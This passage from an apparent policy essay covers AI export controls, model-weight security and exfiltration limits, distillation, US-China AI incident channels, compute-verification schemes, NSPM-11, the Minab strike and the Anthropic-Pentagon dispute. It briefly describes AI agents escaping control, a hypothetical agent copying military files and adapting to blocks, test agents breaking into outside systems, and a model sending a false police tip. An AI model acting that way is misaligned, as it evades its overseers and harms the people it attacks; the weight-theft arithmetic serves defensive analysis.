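China may soon have broader rules. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the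 Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

China's draft would restrict where a model runs, while the American order restricted who could use it. China's approach is easier to enforce, because a company knows where its servers are, but a foreign spy or criminal could still use the model from abroad. If Beijing later holds back its best open-weight models, criminals will have to wait longer for them, and so will the many American companies that have built products on Chinese models.

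### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without an account or any safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, $1,000 |
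| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts for several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a routine operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

AI agents weaken the protection these levels give, because much of the difference between attackers is in how much skilled labour they have. Ten experts working for four months put in about 6,400 hours. At the $1 to $10 an hour estimated earlier for machine debugging, that work would cost $6,400 to $64,000, so a single professional could afford nearly as much labour as a syndicate. This comparison exaggerates what agents can do, because they cannot break into a building or recruit an old friend inside the company. Still, a company that reached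 level 3 in 2024 and has not changed its security since should probably no longer count on that level of protection.

A company can slow the theft of an AI model by limiting how much data leaves its servers. One rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second sends out roughly 1.6 megabytes of text a second. A thief who disguised a 500-gigabyte model as ordinary answers from that rack would need more than three days, even if the rack served no real customers. But a datacentre with 1,000 racks could send out the same file in about five minutes, so the company has to set the limit for each rack.

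Stronger protection depends on hardware. In confidential computing, a chip keeps the weights encrypted and unlocks them only inside a protected area that even the server's administrator cannot read. A tamper-proof module would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues included both measures in *AI Security Priorities*, their July 2026 study. They interviewed more than 20 leaders, refined the resulting list of measures in a workshop, and had participants rank them by importance and by cost-effectiveness. The table shows the top six in each ranking.

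| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Shared library of security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Standards for red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for agents |
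| 5 | Research on secure code generation | Study of how AI might attack its own servers |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |

Auditing protocols, tamper-proof modules, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system is secure) and risk management for agents are the last four of the ten most important measures. Both hardware measures are in the top ten, but neither is among the six most cost-effective. New hardware is expensive and slow to develop, and a company that builds it alone pays the full cost even though the public also benefits. Governments therefore have good reason to share the cost.

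With so few participants, a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little. Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, helped design the interviews and the workshop, so the high rank for red-teaming standards deserves some suspicion. RAND told its independent reviewers about this conflict of interest and asked them to look for its effects.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without access to the stronger model's weights. This can require only a modest amount of text. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek improved several small models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own larger model.

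If each example takes 10,000 tokens, 800,000 examples come to 8 billion tokens. A thousand accounts could collect them in eight days if each produced a million tokens a day, which is about what Epoch AI estimated for the average Meta employee. A provider that looks at one account at a time would see nothing unusual. It has to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar questions or shared payment details, but the copier can respond by buying access through resellers. Providers can also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which gives copiers less to learn from but makes the model less useful to honest customers.

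On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) explains that distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

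An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view is more plausible, because distillation can explain how a follower gets close to a model already on sale, but the follower still needs chips, good engineers and its own reinforcement learning. American companies also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the objection is to copying a competitor without permission. Horizon reports that a presidential memorandum in June told the NSA to help willing companies defend themselves against such copying.

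### How long denial lasts

Once an open-weight model is as capable as a closed one, refusing someone an account or guarding the closed model's weights no longer keeps that capability from them. The lag between the two therefore roughly limits how long these measures can work. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October) measured a longer lag in hacking. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer than either figure. Developers can also train open-weight models to do well on benchmarks, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

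Nobody knows how large the lag would be without chip controls, so it does not measure what they achieve. As a rough calculation, if only compute affected capability, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind, by the formula used earlier for a sabotaged project. A lag of three months would mean having three quarters of the leader's compute. If Chinese developers have much less than that, they must be making up the difference with better methods, published research and distillation. Even if chip controls do little to delay a country's best model, they still reduce how many copies of a model it can run.

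### Denial and resilience

Critics of denying access argue that controls leak, concentrate power and slow down defenders, so governments should spend on withstanding attacks instead. Kapoor and colleagues make a related case, putting most weight on resilience. There is evidence for each complaint. On leaks, investigators had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. On concentrated power, Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers" when officials chose who could use new models. On defenders, the June order took Mythos away from security teams who were using it to find flaws.

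The earlier example of a million web servers shows what each approach contributes. Suppose defenders use a new model to find a flaw on the first day and take ten weeks to prepare a patch, as PHP's developers did. Criminals cannot attack until they can download an equally good model. The slowest fifth of owners take a year on average to install the patch.

| Case | Unpatched when criminals get the model | Total exposure afterwards, in server-days |
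|---|---|---|
| Three-month lag | 34% | 73 million |
| Six-and-a-half-month lag | 15% | 52 million |
| Three-month lag, slowest owners take 90 days | 31% | 19 million |
| Six-and-a-half-month lag, slowest owners take 90 days | 5% | 4.5 million |

A longer lag reduces the number of servers open on the first day more than faster patching does, but faster patching reduces total exposure more. Doing both works far better than doing either alone, because the extra time helps little unless defenders use it. The example overstates the benefit of denial, since criminals can sometimes work out a flaw from its patch before they have the better model.

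The argument about money is weaker than the others. A licensing rule costs the government little compared with replacing old equipment in thousands of clinics, and much of the cost falls on companies that lose sales. Cancelling it would not free up much money for hospitals. The stronger objection is that officials who have restricted a technology may believe they have dealt with the danger, and so neglect the repairs. A Council on Foreign Relations expert, in an analysis described by EconoTimes, avoids this mistake by treating tighter chip controls as a way to gain time for upgrading encryption.

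How much these controls concentrate power depends on which one a government uses. A limit on chip exports mostly affects foreign buyers, while a list of approved users lets officials favour some domestic companies over others. Securing model weights raises this concern least, because it prevents theft without restricting which customers a company may serve.

Restricting access also does more good where defences take longer to build. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and produce, and better ventilation in public buildings would take years. A control that delayed a dangerous biological ability by six months might therefore be worth keeping even if some people got around it. A government has little reason to keep restricting hacking tools that criminals can already download.

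## Agreements between rival states

Export controls may slow a rival, but they cannot stop it from building AI with its own chips and engineers. They also don't prevent either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Addressing either problem requires some cooperation between governments that distrust each other. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about incidents, but not to limit what either builds.

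### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed interest in talks to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and that he left chip export controls out of the proposal.

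Both governments confirmed a deal within the week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ in only a few words. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for "SI incidents", with the next exchange due "by November 2026". China's State Council used "AI" in place of both terms and scheduled the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments called it the "next" exchange because China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during the September trade talks as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

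The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Beijing's statement used "AI". The difference could matter in a dispute, because most people outside the administration use "superintelligence" to mean something that does not exist yet. An official who read "SI incident" that way would not have to report any incident involving existing AI systems.

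On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders discussed AI there on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day he rejected global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

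The most specific result is an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", as Bessent describes it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers far more than the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

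The exchange due by November consisted only of a conversation between the two presidents. Accounts of the summit mention no separate session of specialists and no exchange of testing methods. China's foreign ministry announced plans to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship but gave no details or date, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

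### An unknown agent in a military network

The United States and China have not said publicly who will staff the incident channel or what will happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

Suppose the defenders of an American naval supply network find an AI agent copying files and changing its method whenever they block it. Its traffic comes from rented servers in Malaysia, and it behaves like a Chinese open-weight model. It might belong to the Chinese military, to a criminal, or to a company anywhere in the world that lost control of it during a hacking test.

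| Time since discovery | Who acts | What they do or say |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Network defenders | Cut off the affected machines and save the logs |
| 1 to 4 hours | US military and White House | Decide whether to use the channel |
| 4 hours | US duty officer | Sends the times, the server addresses and a fingerprint of the agent's code, and asks China to stop the agent if it can |
| 5 hours | Chinese duty officer | Confirms receipt and says that an investigation has begun |
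| 5 to 48 hours | Chinese officials | Question their own forces, AI developers and cloud companies |
| 2 days | Chinese government | Replies that the agent is Chinese and escaped, that it isn't Chinese, or that nobody knows yet |

The American message can leave out the name of the network and how the defenders caught the agent. The Chinese side can still search its own records for the addresses and the fingerprint. It may find nothing even if it searches honestly, because anyone can run an open-weight model, and the model's country of origin is weak evidence of who is operating it.

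Bessent described a slightly different use of the channel, in which each side warns the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would be quicker when it works, since the owner knows most about the agent. But owners often find out late, so in many cases the victim will have to contact the other side first. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to discover that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police.

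A reply is useful only if it would be less likely from an attacker than from someone who had an accident. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{accident} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{accident})}$$

Here "accident" covers anything China did not order. Suppose American officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60 per cent. China would deny an attack 95 per cent of the time if it was innocent and 90 per cent of the time if it was guilty, so a denial lowers the estimate only to 59 per cent. Suppose instead that China offers to halt the agent at 09:15 and the traffic stops then. If an innocent China would manage this 80 per cent of the time, and a guilty one would give up its operation 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls from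 60 to 27 per cent. These numbers are guesses, and a spy who already has the files loses nothing by stopping. Still, governments should build the channel around actions the other side can observe. A developer that can halt its models within seconds, as OpenAI says it can, gives its government such an action to offer.

Two days may also be too long. The AsiaOne report on the experts' hotline proposal includes a warning that one country's automated defences could set off the other's before anyone understood what had happened. It also cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts that the existing military hotline is useful. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident in February 2023. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

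As a partial answer, the two governments could agree in advance on a few short messages that a duty officer may send without permission, such as "received, investigating" and "we are stopping it". Even that would require Beijing to let a fairly junior officer speak to Americans. The ABC News report on the September summit mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which could include such a rule.

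### The hotline and the incidents-at-sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The next year the two governments set up a direct teletype line between Washington and Moscow. They chose text over voice because it leaves a record and gives translators time. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to help the ship. The Soviet navy could check this by watching the aircraft.

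The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea covers behaviour before a crisis. American and Soviet captains had been manoeuvring dangerously around each other's ships, sometimes colliding. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and to give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review what had gone wrong.

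The AI channel resembles the hotline, but the two countries have so far agreed on nothing like the naval rules or the yearly review. They may need these most, because officers who already know each other will read an alert with less suspicion. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes.

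Who attends the talks matters. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a meeting in Geneva in May 2024 to which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion turned to politics and trade. The present dialogue began inside trade talks, so this could easily happen again. A trade dispute could also disrupt the dialogue, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January.

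When two ships collide, both captains can see what happened and which country the other ship belongs to, but an AI agent may leave few traces and no sign of its owner. An agreement could partly address this by requiring developers to give agents in hacking tests a digital signature that a contact point can confirm. Attackers wouldn't use one, but signatures would have made it easy to identify the several companies whose test agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

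### Why limits need verification and warnings do not

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September deal as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental war. These measures are not enforced and leave each side free to build what it likes, whereas arms control limits what states may have or do.

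A state loses little by sending honest warnings, even if its rival doesn't do the same, because the warnings make the rival less likely to misread the state's accidents. But a state that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may fall behind for good. Limits therefore need verification, meaning checks that each side can rely on without trusting the other.

MacCarthy and Schonander want a dialogue in which the United States and China each explain how they test for a few dangers, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, without either making its precautions depend on the other's. They would keep export controls out of the talks. They think the two sides could discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but that the United States should not press China to restrict such models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold China back. They quote Chris McGuire,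 a former Biden administration official, who wants to go further, with an agreement that puts some constraints on both countries. They also quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines, but they considered that more than the next phase of talks could deliver.

Ten weeks later the two governments agreed to a channel but not to the red lines, which was half of what Triolo had hoped for. MacCarthy and Schonander were probably too cautious about the channel and right about the rest. But they pass quickly over a risk of exchanging testing methods. A good test for hacking ability also shows how to improve it, so each side will hold back its best tests.

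### Checking a limit step by step

If the two countries agreed to cap the computation used to train any model, the usual plan for checking compliance would start with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how states could oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips without exposing each other's secrets.

Inspectors would first need to count the chips. A few factories make nearly all of them, so records of production and sales give a total for new chips. Those already sold are harder, especially the smuggled ones. The time that hidden chips need for a forbidden training run is

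$$t = \frac{C}{n \times f \times u}$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, n the number of chips, f the top speed of each chip, and u the share of that speed that the run achieves. Nvidia's H100, an older chip about as fast at arithmetic as the H200, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The table assumes that u is 40 per cent.

| Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
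|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.5 million chips in its newest large racks. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of them, they would overlook the computing power of 86,000 H100s, enough to exceed the lower limit in less than half a day. Counting chips is therefore a good way to rule out a secret programme on the scale of the largest companies, but not to enforce a low limit.

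The inspectors would also have to find the datacentres. The 35,000 chips in that missing 1 per cent would draw about 60 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from satellites and from anyone who reads the electricity company's records. But a thousand H100s need only a little over one megawatt and could go unnoticed in a factory.

Finding a datacentre doesn't reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so devices on the cables between them could detect it. The operator could also save the model's weights at intervals, locked with a code. An inspector would pick a few intervals at random, rerun them on a trusted computer and check whether the results matched the saved weights. The inspector's country should learn only that the run was allowed. This is hard to achieve because both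 sides must trust equipment that either might have tampered with.

Baker and colleagues find that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to detect violations of an agreement. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each approach independently missed half of all violations, all six together would miss about 1 in 64. But the first three work mainly on chips that inspectors know about. At a secret site, only the three that rely on people might work, and at the same miss rate they would together miss 1 violation in 8.

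If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips from a country's declaration and find them all in place, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the declared chips are missing. This check cannot detect chips that the country never declared. An agreement therefore also needs to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, which governments dislike because a site might be a weapons laboratory.

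Whistleblowers are the best hope of finding such a site. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it within a year is 87 per cent. If AI agents do most of the research and only 20 people need to know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The technology that makes a limit seem necessary therefore also makes violations harder to detect. A Chinese engineer would also take a much greater personal risk than an American one by speaking to a foreign inspector.

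Rival states have not tried most of these measures with each other. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Counting chips and visiting datacentres could start within months of an agreement, because they mostly need people and records. Trustworthy monitoring of what the chips run will probably take years. Until then, a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial limit, since a datacentre that is switched off stops drawing power. But a halt would also cut off every hospital and business that uses the same chips.

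### A treaty ready to sign

MIRI, the institute that objected to deterrence by sabotage, published a full draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to put them in monitored sites. People could keep using existing AI.

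The table makes the strict figure of 16 chips look more reasonable. A hidden cluster of that size would need five years to reach the main limit, so inspectors could miss quite a few of them. But a smuggler who combined 60 such clusters could reach the limit in a month.

A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 81 times as many. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. In principle this closes the gap, but research happens in conversations and on ordinary computers, where inspectors cannot count it. The ban would also make it a crime to publish some kinds of mathematics, which democracies would find hard to accept and even harder to enforce.

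MIRI judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could undermine it and the political will did not exist. A year later, there are far more chips to find and the models are much stronger, while political will has grown only enough for a telephone line between governments. The draft's burdens, including the most intrusive inspection regime in history, are still justified for those who consider superintelligence likely to kill everyone, but others would be accepting them to prevent something uncertain.

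### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Advanced chips are like enriched uranium in that very few places can make them and large quantities are hard to hide. Inspectors can borrow a method from the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and checked what came out of the gate. This method would suit a chip-packaging plant well. There is also some hope that rivals can reach agreements despite their distrust, since the United States and the Soviet Union did so while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other.

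An AI agreement would be harder to inspect than a nuclear one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect a loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. Physics sets that amount, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls with every improvement in training, so inspectors would have to keep revising their threshold. A country can also cut up a missile in front of witnesses, but it cannot prove that it has deleted the last copy of a model that fits on a portable drive.

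Nuclear arms control also moved at a different pace. The first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites to check compliance, and Moscow did not accept regular inspections of its missile sites until 15 years later. Governments owned the missiles, but private companies own most AI chips and use them mainly for ordinary business, so inspectors could steal trade secrets.

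The ban on biological weapons may be a closer precedent for the part of a treaty that covers research. It covers knowledge and equipment that legitimate laboratories also use, and it took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme for years. States could secretly break a ban on AI research in the same way, but they would have a fair chance of verifying a limit on very large training runs.

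### What other countries can do

Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. Without waiting for a treaty, these three governments could require factories to record the serial number and buyer of each chip, so that later inspectors have a reliable count to start from. Countries that rent out computing power, such as Malaysia, could keep a register of large datacentres and their customers. This would be in their own interest, because they may be blamed if an AI agent attacks somebody from their servers.

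They could also ask to join the incident channel. In the hypothetical case, the quickest way to stop the agent is to call the company that owns the servers in Malaysia, and neither Washington nor Beijing can order that company to act.

A network of national AI safety institutes has shared research on testing since November 2024, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that it excludes China. A country that both sides tolerate, such as Singapore, could host technical meetings that include Chinese testers. The host could also build prototype monitoring devices and test them against attack. Each side might trust these devices more than the other's equipment.

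Governments disagree about which forum should govern AI. Two days after the September deal, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China has also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Trump opposes global regulation. Smaller states would have more of a voice at the United Nations, but any rule binding the two leading powers would still need their consent. A register of chips needs the consent of only the few countries that make them.

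## The government's own use of AI, and checks on it

Governments that test, restrict and negotiate over AI also want to use it themselves, because their staff often have more to read and analyze than they have time for. Intelligence agencies collect more pictures and messages than their analysts can examine, and network defenders face more alerts than they can check. Military planners seldom have time to work out more than a few options, and regulators receive thousands of pages from the companies they supervise.

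By most accounts, an out-of-date target file led American forces to bomb a school in 2026. Suppose an army keeps files on 20,000 possible targets, and an analyst needs two hours to check that a file is still accurate. Checking them all once a year takes 40,000 hours, or 20 people working full time. If AI agents could do this for $1 to $10 an hour, as they do when debugging software, each full check would cost $40,000 to $400,000, and the army could afford one every month.

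### What NSPM-11 orders

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), it aims to speed up the use of advanced AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies and to improve protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The table lists the main orders in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) and the dates their deadlines fell.

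| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, then review them every year | 3 September |
| Plan secure computing, including high-security AI datacentres and a test range | 3 September |
| Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September |
| Change purchasing so that agencies quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors | 3 October |
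| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | 3 October |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | 3 October |

The Pentagon's existing rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, require designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but they do not require a person to approve each attack. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that an update to the directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

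Under NSPM-11, agencies must also make sure that no company can switch off an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year. It must report the exception to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require it to tell Congress.

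The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's treatment of civil liberties "lip service". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since it doesn't restrict surveillance that the law permits. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for what their AI does, but that accountability is a weaker safeguard if they have no time to check the AI's work.

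### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two figures may not cover the same targets, since only the first is for targets that were struck.

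A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The minutes available for each check depend on the staff:

$$t = \frac{1440 \times R}{N \times k}$$

R is the number of reviewers on duty at any moment, N is the number of targets, and k is the number of people who each check every target. The staffing figures in the table are assumptions.

| Reviewers on duty | People who check each target | Time per check |
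|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 10 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| 50 | 3 | 24 minutes |
| 200 | 3 | 96 minutes |

Staffing the last row in 12-hour shifts takes 400 people. An army can supply that many, and an hour and a half per target is enough to look at recent pictures and ask a lawyer. But if one commander has to approve every strike, that commander has only the time per target shown in the first row, however large the staff. At that speed the commander is in effect approving the staff's procedure and can do little about the individual target.

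The table is too harsh in one respect, because planners choose many targets long before a war and have time to check them. But those early checks lose value as buildings change hands. Speed also increases the number of mistakes. If 1 per cent of 1,000 files a day are wrong and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those, one wrong strike gets through every day. At 20 files a day, one would get through about every seven weeks.

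### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder reports an estimated 120 children killed. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT.

President Trump suggested that Iran might be to blame. On 11 March the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, and officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list.

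Later reports disagree about why nobody corrected the error. According to a Los Angeles Times account relayed by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note went unseen in systems that did not exchange data. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that the targeting software repeatedly displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Newsweek also lists over-reliance on AI as a cause. Palantir responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

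The accounts of the lost note and the ignored warnings could both be true, and both could have happened without AI. An officer working from a paper list with the same outdated entry could have bombed the same school. It is plausible that AI still contributed by speeding up the work so much that rechecking looked like an obstacle, but there is little published evidence for this. If CNN's sources are right, the software's advice was correct and people overrode it.

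Rechecking would probably have taken little staff time. If 100 of 1,000 files were old and each needed half an hour with new satellite pictures, the work would take 50 hours, or about two extra people on duty around the clock. Software could hold back any file past a certain age until somebody attached recent evidence, and a hold is harder to ignore than a warning. Agents could do much of the searching beforehand.

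Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the same block contained buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which were lawful targets. The legal question is therefore mostly how hard the officers tried to find out what the school building was. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings, which were still secret as of 26 November.

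### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The war began the day after the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. That order arose from a dispute over who decides what a military AI may do.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

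Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. It also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency may, for example, buy location records from data brokers. Such purchases mattered less when few people had time to read the records.

The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions if officials telephoned during an operation, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies that operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in it.

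On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so it had to challenge the designation in two courts.

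| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work |
| Result | Unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Lawful, by two votes to one |
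| Main reason | Anthropic cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it | Anthropic shapes each new version in training, whatever its motives |

The district judge, Rita Lin, pointed out that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but held that it may not punish one for its opinions.

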